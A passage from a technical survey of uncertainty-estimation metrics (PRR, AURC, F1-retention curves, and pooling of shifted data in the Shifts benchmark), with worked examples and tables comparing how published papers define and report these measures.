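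Traub and colleagues attribute the problem to shortcomings of AURC itself and argue that AUGRC isolates the classifier's performance. AUGRC splits into a ranking term and a term that depends only on accuracy, but subtracting the ideal area would not remove the effect of accuracy either, because the remainder is $(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})$. At a failure AUROC of 0.8, the remainder is 0.042 for a model with 70% accuracy and 0.018 for one with 90% accuracy. With either area, ranking mistakes badly adds little to the score when the model makes few of them.

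### Dividing by the gain of the ideal ranking

The remedy is to express the result as a share of what a perfect ranking could have gained. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) does this:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{score}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{ideal}}},$$

where each $A$ is an area under an error curve. A useless score gets 0, an ideal one gets 1, and a score that ranks worse than chance gets a negative value. Papers that plot quality instead of error reverse the signs in both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The three models in the table above have PRRs of 0, 0.625 and 0.95.

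Normalised AURC, which Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2023, applies the same scaling to the risk-coverage curve but runs in the other direction:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{e - \text{AURC}^*}.$$

Normalised AURC is 0 for an ideal ranking and 1 for a random one, so it equals one minus the PRR of the same curve. In the ten-prediction example it is 0.52. Traub and colleagues object that normalised AURC is a linear function of AURC and so has the same faults. This is true for any one model, since rescaling the area does not change how heavily it counts a mistake among the most confident predictions.

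With right-or-wrong errors and rejected cases counted as correct, PRR has a much simpler form. The formula for AUGRC, written in terms of the error rate, is

$$A_{\text{score}} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,e(1-e) + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2.$$

Subtracting this from the random area $e/2$ gives the gain of the score, and subtracting $e^2/2$ from $e/2$ gives the gain of the ideal ranking:

$$A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{score}} = e(1-e)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{ideal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}e(1-e).$$

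The factor $e(1-e)$ cancels, leaving

$$\text{PRR} = 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1.$$

In the example, the failure AUROC is 0.714, so the PRR is 0.43. Calculating PRR from the areas gives the same result, (0.15 − 0.105)/(0.15 − 0.045) = 0.43. This version of PRR separates ranking from accuracy completely, but it is only failure AUROC on a different scale. Credit analysts call the rescaled value the Gini coefficient.

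PRR therefore shares the main weakness of failure AUROC. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, PRR would have risen from 0.87 to 0.96 as they damaged the classifier. This matters in practice because a method of estimating uncertainty can also change the classifier, for instance by changing how it is trained. For this reason, Traub and colleagues judge the two together. A comparison between models should report the error rate alongside PRR.

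### Errors of different sizes

The link with AUROC does not hold when errors vary in size, as they do for translations or temperature forecasts. AUROC is defined only for predictions that are either right or wrong, and it counts each misordered pair equally. PRR gives a misordered pair more weight the more the two errors differ.

Suppose four forecasts have errors of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. One uncertainty score ranks the forecasts in order of error, except that it swaps the two with the smallest errors. Another swaps only the two with the largest. To compute an AUROC, an evaluator must first choose an error threshold above which a forecast counts as wrong.

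| Errors, from most to least certain | PRR | AUROC if errors above 0.05 are wrong | AUROC if errors above 0.5 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0.1, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Each score swaps one pair of neighbours. The second swap lowers PRR much more, because it leaves the largest error in place for longer. Which score has the higher AUROC depends on the threshold. This is a good reason to use PRR for graded errors, and Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) prefer PRR to AUROC for this reason in *Decoding Uncertainty*, a study of how language models choose their words.

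The result then depends on the quality measure. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* scores the same sentence graphs with several measures of similarity to the correct graph, keeping the uncertainty scores fixed. With one uncertainty score, a program called IBM-Parser has a higher PRR than another, SPRING, under Smatch++ (0.266 against 0.221) but a slightly lower one under SemBLEU (0.162 against 0.170).

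### Leaving out the rejected cases

Many papers compute PRR from the average error or quality of the retained predictions only. The random line is then flat, because a random selection has the same expected error rate at every retention fraction. The formula for PRR looks the same, but its values can be very different. This table applies six versions to three rankings of seven right predictions and three wrong ones. For the versions that leave out rejected cases, the areas are simple means over the retention fractions in steps of 0.1.

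| Version of PRR | Mistakes at 3, 8, 10 | Mistakes at 1, 8, 10 | Mistakes at 5, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected cases count as correct | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rejected cases left out | 0.48 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Left out, rejection up to 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.02 |
| Left out, rejection up to 30% | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| Left out, rejection up to 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.43 |
| Left out, no random baseline | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

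Moving one mistake from position 3 to position 1 lowers PRR from 0.43 to 0.24 if rejected cases count as correct, and from 0.48 to −0.16 if they are left out. The new ranking therefore beats chance under the first convention but not under the second. The difference comes from the smallest retained sets, which weigh as heavily as they do in AURC when rejected cases are left out.

Stopping at a rejection rate of 50% removes those small sets, and the two rankings get the same score. The score then no longer depends on the order within the most certain half. The ranking with mistakes at 5, 6 and 8 has the best full-range score of the three when rejected cases are left out, because its four most certain predictions are all correct. But over the first 50% of rejections it does slightly worse than chance, because its two most uncertain predictions are correct and rejecting them raises the average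 error of the rest.

If the evaluator stops even earlier, PRR mainly tests the few most uncertain cases. At 10%, the only rejected prediction in the example is the last one, and the score is perfect if that prediction is wrong, wherever the other mistakes are.

Leaving out rejected cases also brings accuracy back into the measure. Suppose a score puts 60% of the mistakes at the very end of the ranking and scatters the other 40% at random among the right answers. Its failure AUROC is 0.8 at any error rate, so its PRR is always 0.6 if rejected cases count as correct. If they are left out, the full-range PRR on a large test set is

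$$\frac{\ln(1-0.6e)}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

This is 0.59 at an error rate of 5%, 0.56 at 30% and 0.51 at 50%. The normalisation fixes the values for random and ideal rankings, but the values in between still change with the error rate. The change is modest here but larger for bad rankings. The lowest possible PRR is about −1.4 at an error rate of 30% and −3.1 at 5%, while the version that counts rejected cases as correct never goes below −1.

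This affects how to read comparisons between models. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* leaves out rejected cases and finds that more accurate parsers tend to have higher PRRs, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.39 for three quality measures. Some of this correlation could come from PRR itself rather than from the uncertainty scores. It is also weak evidence because it rests on only six parsers. The same study has a cleaner comparison between two parsers with almost identical accuracy, at 0.838 by Smatch++. Their average PRRs are 0.183 and 0.154, and accuracy cannot explain that gap.

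### Where PRR came from and how it changed

Recent papers credit PRR either to the 2017 study of a spoken English exam by Malinin and colleagues or to *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, a later paper on translation and speech recognition. The exam study and Malinin's thesis both replace the model's rejected grades with human grades. The ranking scores in the thesis, such as 22.8 for the Gaussian process, are in effect PRRs multiplied by 100.

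*How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* cites the 2017 paper for PRR but leaves out the rejected cases. Four other recent papers on language models do the same, though they differ from one another in other ways.

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a small language model hands its uncertain decisions to a larger one. They stop the curve at a rejection rate of 50% so that excessive rejection does not inflate the quality of the remaining decisions. Their test data consist of 2,411 steps in simulated household tasks, of which another language model judged 1,555 right and 856 wrong. Because these labels are binary, the PRRs can be compared with the values that failure AUROC would give.

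| Uncertainty score | Computed from | Failure AUROC | 2 × AUROC − 1 | Published PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | chosen action | 0.710 | 0.42 | 0.424 |
| Perplexity | chosen action | 0.684 | 0.37 | 0.399 |
| Sequence probability | written reasoning | 0.682 | 0.36 | 0.279 |
| Number of distinct meanings | chosen action | 0.545 | 0.09 | 0.144 |

Perplexity and sequence probability, two scores built from the model's word probabilities, have almost the same AUROC in these rows, but their PRRs differ by 0.12. This is probably because more of the AUROC of the score computed from the reasoning comes from how it ranks confident steps, which the shortened curve ignores. The published PRR is arguably more relevant than AUROC for a system that will never hand over more than half of its decisions, but neither measure can be calculated from the other.

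Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, looked for invented content in automatic transcripts. They stopped at 10% for VoxPopuli (parliamentary speech) and at 30% for CALLHOME (telephone calls). They chose these limits to roughly reflect how often the models invent content, which is 1% to 6% of the time on VoxPopuli, depending on the language and model, and 16% to 21% on CALLHOME.

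This focuses the measure on the share of cases in each collection that a user might plausibly reject. But the range then varies between the collections with the error rate, which a ranking measure should exclude. For one model, mean token entropy has a PRR of 0.43 on the speeches and 0.59 on the calls, but those figures alone do not show that it ranks errors better on the calls.

Hashimoto and colleagues print the formula without the random baseline, as the area for the model's ranking divided by the area for the ideal one. With this version, a random ranking of the ten predictions would score 0.75 on average, as the last row of the earlier table shows. For a model with a 5% error rate on a large test set, a random ranking would score 0.95. The ratio could also never be negative, because the quality scores in the formula lie between 0 and 1.

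Yet their results include many negative values, down to −0.61, and they explain in a footnote that PRR becomes negative when right answers get higher uncertainty than wrong ones. The results therefore cannot come from the printed formula. They probably include the baseline, which could be checked in the code that Hashimoto and colleagues have released. Anyone who used the printed formula would get much higher numbers and might mistake a useless score for a good one.

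*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), a paper on comparing a model's alternative answers, includes the baseline in the formula. It too stops the curve early, at a maximum rejection rate marked on one of its plots.

### Which published values can be compared?

The five papers use the same name for measures that differ in range, baseline or definition of quality.

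| Paper | Range of rejection rates | Random baseline in the formula | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* | 0 to 100% | yes | similarity to the correct graph |
| Piatrashyn and colleagues | 0 to 50% | yes | right or wrong |
| Waldendorf and colleagues | 0 to 10% or 0 to 30% | yes | graded scores of meaning or translation quality |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | 0 to a marked maximum | yes | AlignScore, a graded measure of factual agreement |
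| Hashimoto and colleagues | not given with the formula | no | several, depending on the task |

The PRRs in these papers cannot be compared directly with one another. Piatrashyn and colleagues report a PRR of 0.42 and Waldendorf and colleagues report one of 0.43, but the two cover different parts of the curve and different kinds of error. Neither can be compared with the 0.183 of an AMR parser.

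Comparisons within a paper are much safer. If several uncertainty scores rank the same predictions and the evaluator uses one quality measure and one range, the random and ideal areas are identical for all of them, so the score with the highest PRR also has the best area over that range. Comparing different models on the same test set is also reasonable if the paper gives their error rates. However, small differences deserve little weight if rejected cases are left out.

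A PRR averaged over several datasets is harder to interpret. Each dataset has its own gap between random and ideal, so equal PRRs can represent very different numbers of avoided errors. PRRs are also more precise on some datasets than on others. Hashimoto and colleagues resampled their test sets 1,000 times to see how much each PRR would change by chance. The standard deviation was usually 0.01 or less for trivia questions, but ranged from about 0.04 to 0.10 for a set of programming problems. A gap of 0.05 between two methods could therefore be convincing on the trivia questions but due to chance on the programming problems.

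For right-or-wrong errors, failure AUROC can be used to compare results across papers. It has one standard definition, and 2 × AUROC − 1 exactly equals the version of PRR that counts rejected cases as correct. Piatrashyn and colleagues publish both figures, so a reader can use their AUROC even if their PRR covers only half of the curve. The results being compared must still come from the same test set, because mistakes are easier to detect in some datasets than in others.

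Graded errors have no such substitute. Two PRRs are comparable only if the papers treat rejected cases the same way, cover the same range, subtract the same baseline and measure quality on the same scale. If a paper published the three areas and the model's overall error alongside the ratio, readers could check the normalisation and recover the raw gain.

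## What does the F1-retention curve measure, and where does its area mislead?

An evaluator can set a tolerance, such as one degree for a temperature forecast, and count a prediction as right if its error is within that tolerance and wrong otherwise. In *Shifts*, Malinin and colleagues used this approach to draw a second curve, the F1-retention curve, because they had two concerns about the error-retention curve. The F1-retention curve shows how well low uncertainty picks out the predictions that are within the tolerance, and a higher curve is better.

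When errors are of similar size, the area under the error-retention curve (R-AUC) depends mostly on accuracy. Suppose a translation system's errors range evenly from 60 to 80 on a 100-point scale. Its average error is 70, so useless uncertainty scores give an R-AUC of 35, and even an ideal ranking lowers it only to 33.3. A system with an average error of 66 and useless scores would do better, with an R-AUC of 33.

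The translation results in *Shifts* follow this pattern. The error there is 100 minus a measure of overlap with a human translation. Single models had an average error of 73.24 and an R-AUC of 34.80, while an ensemble of three had 72.80 and 34.57. With uninformative uncertainty scores, R-AUC is half the average error, so the ensemble's better translations alone would lower it by 0.22. The actual drop was 0.23, so better ranking accounts for almost none of it.

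The other concern is that in regression, noise in the correct answers can account for most of the error that remains at low retention fractions. With a tolerance of one degree, this noise matters only for forecasts whose error is close to one degree.

The first concern comes partly from the task itself. If all errors are about the same size, sending the worst cases to a person helps little more than sending random ones, and R-AUC correctly reflects this. In the translation example, a tolerance of 70 would make half of the predictions acceptable, and the area under the F1-retention curve would range from 0.45 for a random ranking to 0.71 for an ideal one. This much wider range comes from treating errors of 69 and 71 as very different.

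### Precision, recall and F1

A prediction is acceptable if its error is at or below a threshold that the evaluator sets for the task. For a classifier, this usually means that the label is correct, although Malinin and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could also consider how risky each kind of mistake is.

Keeping a prediction then amounts to guessing that it is acceptable. Suppose the model keeps $k$ predictions, of which $t$ are acceptable, and the whole test set contains $m$ acceptable predictions. Two quantities describe how good the guesses are:

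- Precision is the share of retained predictions that are acceptable, $t/k$.
- Recall is the share of acceptable predictions that the model retains, $t/m$.

The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. It simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{t}{k} \cdot \frac{t}{m}}{\frac{t}{k} + \frac{t}{m}} = \frac{2t}{k+m}.$$

F1 is twice the number of acceptable predictions retained, divided by the sum of the number of predictions retained and the total number of acceptable predictions. Here are its values for the ten predictions with mistakes at positions 3, 8 and 10.

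| Predictions retained | Acceptable ones retained | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.769 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.857 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.824 |

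The area under this curve, called F1-AUC, is 0.60 by the trapezoid rule. A random ranking would average 0.53 and an ideal one would get 0.70. Every F1-retention curve starts near zero, because a model that keeps very few predictions has low recall however good they are. The height of the right-hand end is $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the acceptable share, or $m$ divided by the size of the test set.

In the formula for precision in *Shifts*, the denominator is always one too small. The formula divides by $N-1$ at the loosest threshold, where the model keeps all $N$ predictions, and by zero at the strictest. The error makes no practical difference on a large test set.

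Other papers use similar names for different curves. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses an F1 curve to measure how well a model checks the individual steps of an answer, scored on the retained steps. The area under it covers only retention fractions from 30% upwards. *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves* (2022) plots an F1 score for finding multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, and lesions the model missed count as missed at every retention fraction. Neither area is comparable with F1-AUC as *Shifts* defines it.

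### A flawless model can score below a poor one

A better ranking can increase F1-AUC, and so can better predictions, as Malinin and colleagues write. But better predictions can also lower it, which Traub and colleagues proved by calculating F1-AUC for an ideal ranking.

Let $c$ be the retention fraction. With an ideal ranking, every retained prediction is acceptable until $c$ reaches $a$, so F1 is $2c/(c+a)$. Beyond that point, the model has already retained all the acceptable predictions, and F1 is $2a/(c+a)$. Adding the areas of the two parts gives

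$$\int_0^a \frac{2c}{c+a}\,dc + \int_a^1 \frac{2a}{c+a}\,dc = 2a\left[1 + \ln\left(\frac{1 + 1/a}{4}\right)\right].$$

With a random ranking, a share $a$ of the retained predictions is acceptable at every retention fraction, so F1 is $2ac/(c+a)$ and the area is

$$2a\left[1 - a\ln\left(\frac{1+a}{a}\right)\right].$$

The next table gives both areas for large test sets. The intermediate ranking, used earlier to test PRR, puts 60% of the unacceptable predictions at the very end and scatters the others at random.

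| Acceptable share | Random ranking | Intermediate ranking | Ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.500 | 0.648 |
| 0.6 | 0.494 | 0.620 | 0.713 |
| 0.8 | 0.562 | 0.631 | 0.679 |
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.650 |
| 1.0 | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.614 |

The area keeps rising as the model improves if the ranking is random, but with an ideal ranking it peaks when about 56% of predictions are acceptable and then falls. A flawless model scores 0.614, which is lower than the score of an ideally ranked model with only 30% acceptable predictions. The same problem occurs with the intermediate ranking, where the area peaks at about 77% acceptable predictions and a model with 60% still scores slightly higher than a flawless one.

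The cause is recall, because F1 counts an acceptable prediction as a miss when the model hands it over, and a better model has more acceptable predictions to hand over. A flawless model that keeps half of its predictions hands over the other half, all acceptable, so its F1 is only 0.667. At the same retention fraction, a model with an acceptable share of 0.5 and an ideal ranking hands over only bad predictions, so its F1 is 1. R-AUC doesn't have this problem, because its value for a flawless model is always zero, the best possible.

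This affects published results. One *Shifts* task is to predict the paths of vehicles around a self-driving car. F1-AUC ranged from 63.5% to 65.1% across the four main models that Malinin and colleagues compared on the evaluation data. A flawless model would have scored 61.4%, lower than all four.

The same flaw can hide the effect of shifted data. An ensemble that predicted the type of precipitation was right 68.2% of the time in familiar climates and 46.7% in unfamiliar ones. With an ideal ranking, these accuracies would give almost equal F1-AUCs of 0.704 and 0.708, slightly better for the shifted data. The corresponding R-AUCs would be 0.051 and 0.142, a clear sign that the shifted data is harder.

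### F1 at 95% retention

Malinin and colleagues also report F1@95%, the height of the F1-retention curve when the model keeps 95% of cases. They chose this operating point on the assumption that a system should reject no more than 5% of its inputs. For an ideal ranking, the value is

$$\frac{2\min(a,\ 0.95)}{0.95 + a}.$$

For an ideally ranked model, F1@95% is 0.774 when the acceptable share is 0.6 and 0.973 when it is 0.9. It reaches 1 at a share of 0.95, then falls slightly to 0.974 when every case is acceptable, because the model must still hand over 5% of them. F1@95% therefore avoids the fault of F1-AUC up to an acceptable share of 0.95, but not above it.

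F1@95% depends little on ranking quality, however. When 60% of predictions are acceptable, a random ranking scores 0.735, only 0.039 below the ideal ranking. A modest gain in accuracy can raise the score by more than that. F1@95% also measures performance only at 95% retention, so it is of little help to someone who plans to hand over 30% of cases.

F1-AUC and F1@95% can move in opposite directions. When Malinin and colleagues replaced one of their single motion-prediction models with an ensemble of five, F1@95% rose from 86.3% to 88.9%, but F1-AUC fell from 63.6% to 63.5%. The acceptable share for both was somewhere between 72% and 85%, a range in which extra accuracy can lower F1-AUC. This may not fully explain the drop, because R-AUC also got worse, rising from 14.32 to 15.16.

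In another case, the area provided useful information that F1@95% did not. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested models that predict a cargo ship's power use, including on simulated data with unusual combinations of speed and weather. An ensemble with built-in knowledge of ship physics had the best F1@95% of four ensembles, at 0.596, but only the third-best F1-AUC, at 0.494. A neural-network ensemble had an F1@95% of 0.595 and an F1-AUC of 0.509. Fewer than half of either ensemble's predictions were acceptable, so F1-AUC was not penalising accuracy here. The neural networks made larger errors on average but ranked them better, and also had the lower R-AUC.

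### Choosing the error threshold

The evaluator has to choose the error threshold, and the choice can determine which model scores highest. For temperature, Malinin and colleagues accept errors of up to one degree, because most people cannot feel a smaller difference. For ship power, *Shifts 2.0* sets the limit at 500 kW, which is strict for models whose root-mean-square errors exceed 1,000 kW. The metric descriptions for translation and vehicle motion specify the error measure but no threshold.

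F1@95% gives an estimate of how strict the missing thresholds were. The 5% of cases handed over could all be acceptable or all be unacceptable, so the share of the test set that is both retained and acceptable lies between $a - 0.05$ and $a$ (if $a$ is at most 0.95). For a translation ensemble with an F1@95% of 0.36, $a$ is therefore between 0.21 and 0.27. The same calculation for the precipitation ensemble gives 0.55 to 0.63, and its actual accuracy was 0.573.

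| Task | Acceptable if | Acceptable share for one ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | within 1°C | 45–53% |
| Precipitation type | right label | 57% |
| Translation | threshold not given with the metric | 21–27% |
| Vehicle motion | threshold not given with the metric | 77–86% |
| Ship power (simulated data) | within 500 kW | 38–45% |

The thresholds thus accepted about four in five motion predictions but only about a quarter of translations. F1-AUC has very different bounds at those two shares, so its values cannot be compared between the tasks.

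Changing the threshold can also reverse the order of two models on the same task. Suppose two temperature models have normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 degree for model A and 1.5 degrees for model B. Both models rank their errors ideally.

| Threshold | Acceptable share, A | Acceptable share, B | F1-AUC, A | F1-AUC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.688 | 0.621 |
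| 1 degree | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.704 | 0.712 |
| 2 degrees | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.631 | 0.675 |

Model A is more accurate at every threshold, but it has the larger area under the F1-retention curve only at half a degree. Model B's area is slightly larger at one degree, the limit used in *Shifts*, and much larger at two degrees.

The choice of threshold can change which of two uncertainty scores has the higher F1-AUC, even when both rank the same predictions. In the earlier four-forecast example comparing PRR with AUROC, the score that swaps the two smallest errors has an F1-AUC of 0.34 at a threshold of 0.05, and the score that swaps the two largest has 0.59. At a threshold of 0.5, the values are 0.68 and 0.60, so the order reverses, as it did for AUROC.

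A threshold also discards the size of the errors. Traub and colleagues object that F1-AUC works only for right-or-wrong errors. With a threshold, it can be computed for graded errors too, but a forecast that is 1.1 degrees off then counts the same as one that is 20 degrees off. R-AUC uses squared error for temperature, so it preserves the difference in size.

This could explain why R-AUC and F1-AUC rank two models differently in the weather results. A neural network run several times with parts switched off at random had a better R-AUC than an ensemble of decision-tree models (1.321 against 1.335), but the tree ensemble had a better F1-AUC (52.36% against 52.29%). The gaps are tiny, but the same reversal appears in the development data.

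Repeating the comparison with several thresholds is a sensible precaution. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) does this when measuring whether uncertainty reveals errors in outlines of brain tumours. It classifies each outline as right or wrong by its Dice score, which measures overlap with a reference outline, and tests cut-offs of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Some tasks have no defensible threshold. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin and colleagues use the F1 curve for estimating ship power but not for outlining brain lesions, on the grounds that an acceptable error cannot always be defined.

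### When the F1 curve is still useful

F1-AUC is a reasonable measure of ranking if the share of acceptable predictions is the same for every score or model in the comparison. This holds whenever several uncertainty scores rank the same predictions with the same acceptability threshold. The areas for random and ideal rankings are then fixed, and moving an unacceptable prediction past an acceptable one, towards the uncertain end, always raises the area.

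F1-AUC penalizes confident mistakes more than R-AUC does and less than AURC does. For seven right predictions and three wrong ones, ordered from most to least confident, F1-AUC is 0.593 with the mistakes at positions 2, 9 and 10, 0.585 with them at 5, 6 and 8, and 0.555 with them at 1, 8 and 10. R-AUC also puts the first ordering ahead but ties the other two, while AURC puts the second ordering first. The number of acceptable predictions in the denominator of F1 keeps the smallest retained sets from dominating the area.

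When acceptable shares differ, the whole curve is more informative than its area. Its height at the right-hand end gives the acceptable share, and its shape just to the left shows whether the first rejections help. F1 always rises when an unacceptable prediction is rejected and falls when an acceptable one is. In the ten-prediction example, rejecting the most uncertain prediction raises F1 from 0.824 to 0.875, and rejecting the next lowers it to 0.800. A flawless model's curve falls from the first rejection, which correctly shows that the model has no predictions worth rejecting.

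The retention fraction with the highest F1 is not necessarily the best one to use in practice, though. Rejecting a small group of cases raises F1 only if the acceptable share within that group is below half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.8, maximizing F1 therefore means keeping a group even if only 41% of its predictions are acceptable. That might suit an application in which human time is expensive and mistakes do little harm. It would be far too lenient for a self-driving car. An evaluator should choose the retention fraction based on how much harm mistakes do and how much human time referrals take.

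## What changes when familiar and shifted data are pooled?

Pooling combines familiar and shifted cases into one test set and ranks them together by uncertainty score, giving one retention curve instead of two. *Shifts* evaluates models this way. The pooled curve depends on how the scores for familiar cases compare with those for shifted cases, a comparison that separate curves cannot show.

### Why pool the data?

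Researchers have usually tested robustness and uncertainty separately. They measured robustness by how much worse a model became on shifted data, and tested uncertainty scores by whether they could be used to distinguish shifted cases from in-domain ones. A common measure of the latter is shift AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted case has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-domain one.

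Malinin and colleagues object that detecting a shift is a different task from detecting errors. OATML illustrates this with a motion-prediction model trained on traffic in Moscow. A few Moscow scenes might have extremely dense traffic that the model predicts badly, so their uncertainty should be high even though they are in-domain. Some Tel Aviv scenes might look much like those in Moscow, and the model could predict them well. A score that was high for every Tel Aviv scene and low for every Moscow scene would detect the shift perfectly, but a system using it would hand over the easy Tel Aviv scenes before the hard Moscow ones.

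A deployed system also has no label that marks a case as shifted. It usually applies one threshold to all cases, so scores from different conditions have to be comparable. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin et al.) criticises WILDS, another benchmark of real-world shifts, for assuming that each case's domain is known.

The weather data in *Shifts* suggest that shifted cases are hard only partly because they are unfamiliar. Some of the forecasts are probably harder to make even in familiar conditions. A temperature ensemble had a mean absolute error of 1.11 degrees on in-domain data and 1.75 on shifted data. When Malinin and colleagues added training data from the missing climates and months, the errors became 1.14 and 1.53 degrees, so about three-fifths of the gap remained.

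### What the pooled area contains

The earlier reading of R-AUC as a chance over two randomly drawn cases, that the first is wrong and ranks as more certain than the second, makes it easy to split the pooled area into parts. Let $w$ be the shifted share of the test set. Both cases are in-domain with probability $(1-w)^2$ and shifted with probability $w^2$. Each of the two mixed orders has probability $w(1-w)$. Therefore

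$$A_{\text{pooled}} = (1-w)^2 A_{\text{in}} + w^2 A_{\text{shift}} + w(1-w)\,(C_{\text{in}} + C_{\text{shift}}).$$

$A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{shift}}$ are the R-AUCs of the two sets on their own. The cross terms compare cases from different sets:

- $C_{\text{in}}$ is the chance that a random in-domain case is wrong and ranks as more certain than a random shifted case.
- $C_{\text{shift}}$ is the chance that a random shifted case is wrong and ranks as more certain than a random in-domain case.

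The formula also holds for errors of different sizes. Each cross term is then the average error of a case from one set when paired with a case from the other, counting the error as zero unless the first case ranks as more certain.

$C_{\text{in}}$ can range from zero to the in-domain error rate, and $C_{\text{shift}}$ from zero to the shifted error rate. Because the shifted error rate is usually higher, a score that is too low on shifted cases can do more damage than one that is too high.

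Subtracting the weighted average of the two separate areas shows what pooling adds:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} - \left[(1-w)A_{\text{in}} + wA_{\text{shift}}\right] = w(1-w)\,(C_{\text{in}} + C_{\text{shift}} - A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{shift}}).$$

If the scores have the same distribution in both sets, a mistake is as likely to rank above a case from the other set as above one from its own. The cross terms then equal the separate areas, and the pooled area is their weighted average.

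### Two opposite scores

Suppose half of the test cases are shifted, and the model is wrong on 10% of in-domain cases and 40% of shifted ones. Its overall error rate is 25%, so a random ranking has an R-AUC of 0.125. Consider two uncertainty scores:

- The shift detector gives every shifted case a higher score than every in-domain case, but ranks at random within each set.
- The overconfident score has a failure AUROC of 0.90 within each set, but ranks every shifted case as more certain than every in-domain case.

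| Quantity | Shift detector | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain area, $A_{\text{in}}$ | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Shifted area, $A_{\text{shift}}$ | 0.200 | 0.104 |
| Cross term $C_{\text{in}}$ | 0.100 | 0 |
| Cross term $C_{\text{shift}}$ | 0 | 0.400 |
| Pooled R-AUC | 0.0875 | 0.1295 |
| Pooled failure AUROC | 0.700 | 0.476 |

With $w = 0.5$, each of the four components has a weight of one quarter. The overconfident score has a much better area than the shift detector on each set separately, but its pooled ranking is worse than chance. It ranks every shifted mistake as more certain than every in-domain case, which alone adds 0.1 to the pooled area. A system that used this score to accept the most certain half of the cases would accept all the shifted cases and be wrong on 40% of them. With the shift detector, it would accept all the in-domain cases and be wrong on 10% of them.

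The shift detector reaches a pooled failure AUROC of 0.70 without any information about which individual predictions are wrong. This score comes entirely from the difference in error rates between the sets, and it would be 0.50 if both sets had the same error rate.

A score can also detect errors perfectly without detecting shift well. Suppose a score ranks every wrong prediction as more uncertain than every right one and otherwise ignores which set a case comes from. With these error rates, its shift AUROC would be only 0.65, because most predictions in both sets are right. An evaluator who chose between scores by shift AUROC would prefer the shift detector, which has an AUROC of 1.00.

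The comparison also depends on the share of shifted data. This table gives the pooled R-AUC for other values of $w$, with the error rates and the rankings within each set unchanged.

| Shifted share $w$ | Random ranking | Shift detector | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0140 |
| 0.10 | 0.0650 | 0.0515 | 0.0484 |
| 0.25 | 0.0875 | 0.0594 | 0.0894 |
| 0.50 | 0.1250 | 0.0875 | 0.1295 |
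| 0.75 | 0.1625 | 0.1344 | 0.1344 |
| 0.90 | 0.1850 | 0.1715 | 0.1204 |
| 1 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.1040 |

The shift detector has the lower area when $w$ is between one-ninth and three-quarters, and the overconfident score has the lower area outside that range. When $w$ is near 0 or 1, most pairs of cases come from the same set, so ranking within that set matters most.

The main weakness of a pooled area is that the benchmark's designer chooses $w$, while a system in use may meet a very different share of shifted cases. Publishing the two cross terms along with the two separate areas would solve this, because readers need all four to calculate the pooled area for the share they expect.

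### The Shifts data and baselines

*Shifts* has three tasks, with data from services run by the technology company Yandex. The evaluation sets contain the following cases.

| Task | Training data | In-domain evaluation data | Shifted evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 3,129,592 records | 561,105 records | 576,626 records from colder climates and later months |
| Translation | 62 million sentence pairs | 3,000 sentences from news articles | 3,063 sentences from Reddit |
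| Vehicle motion | 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain or snow | 26,865 scenes of the same kind | 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain or snow |

About half of the weather and translation cases are shifted. For vehicle motion, 27% of the scenes are shifted, but a scene can contain several vehicles whose paths the model must predict, and the published average errors imply a shifted share of 20%. Yandex chose more scenes on which its own motion-prediction system made mistakes, so the vehicle-motion results do not describe ordinary driving.

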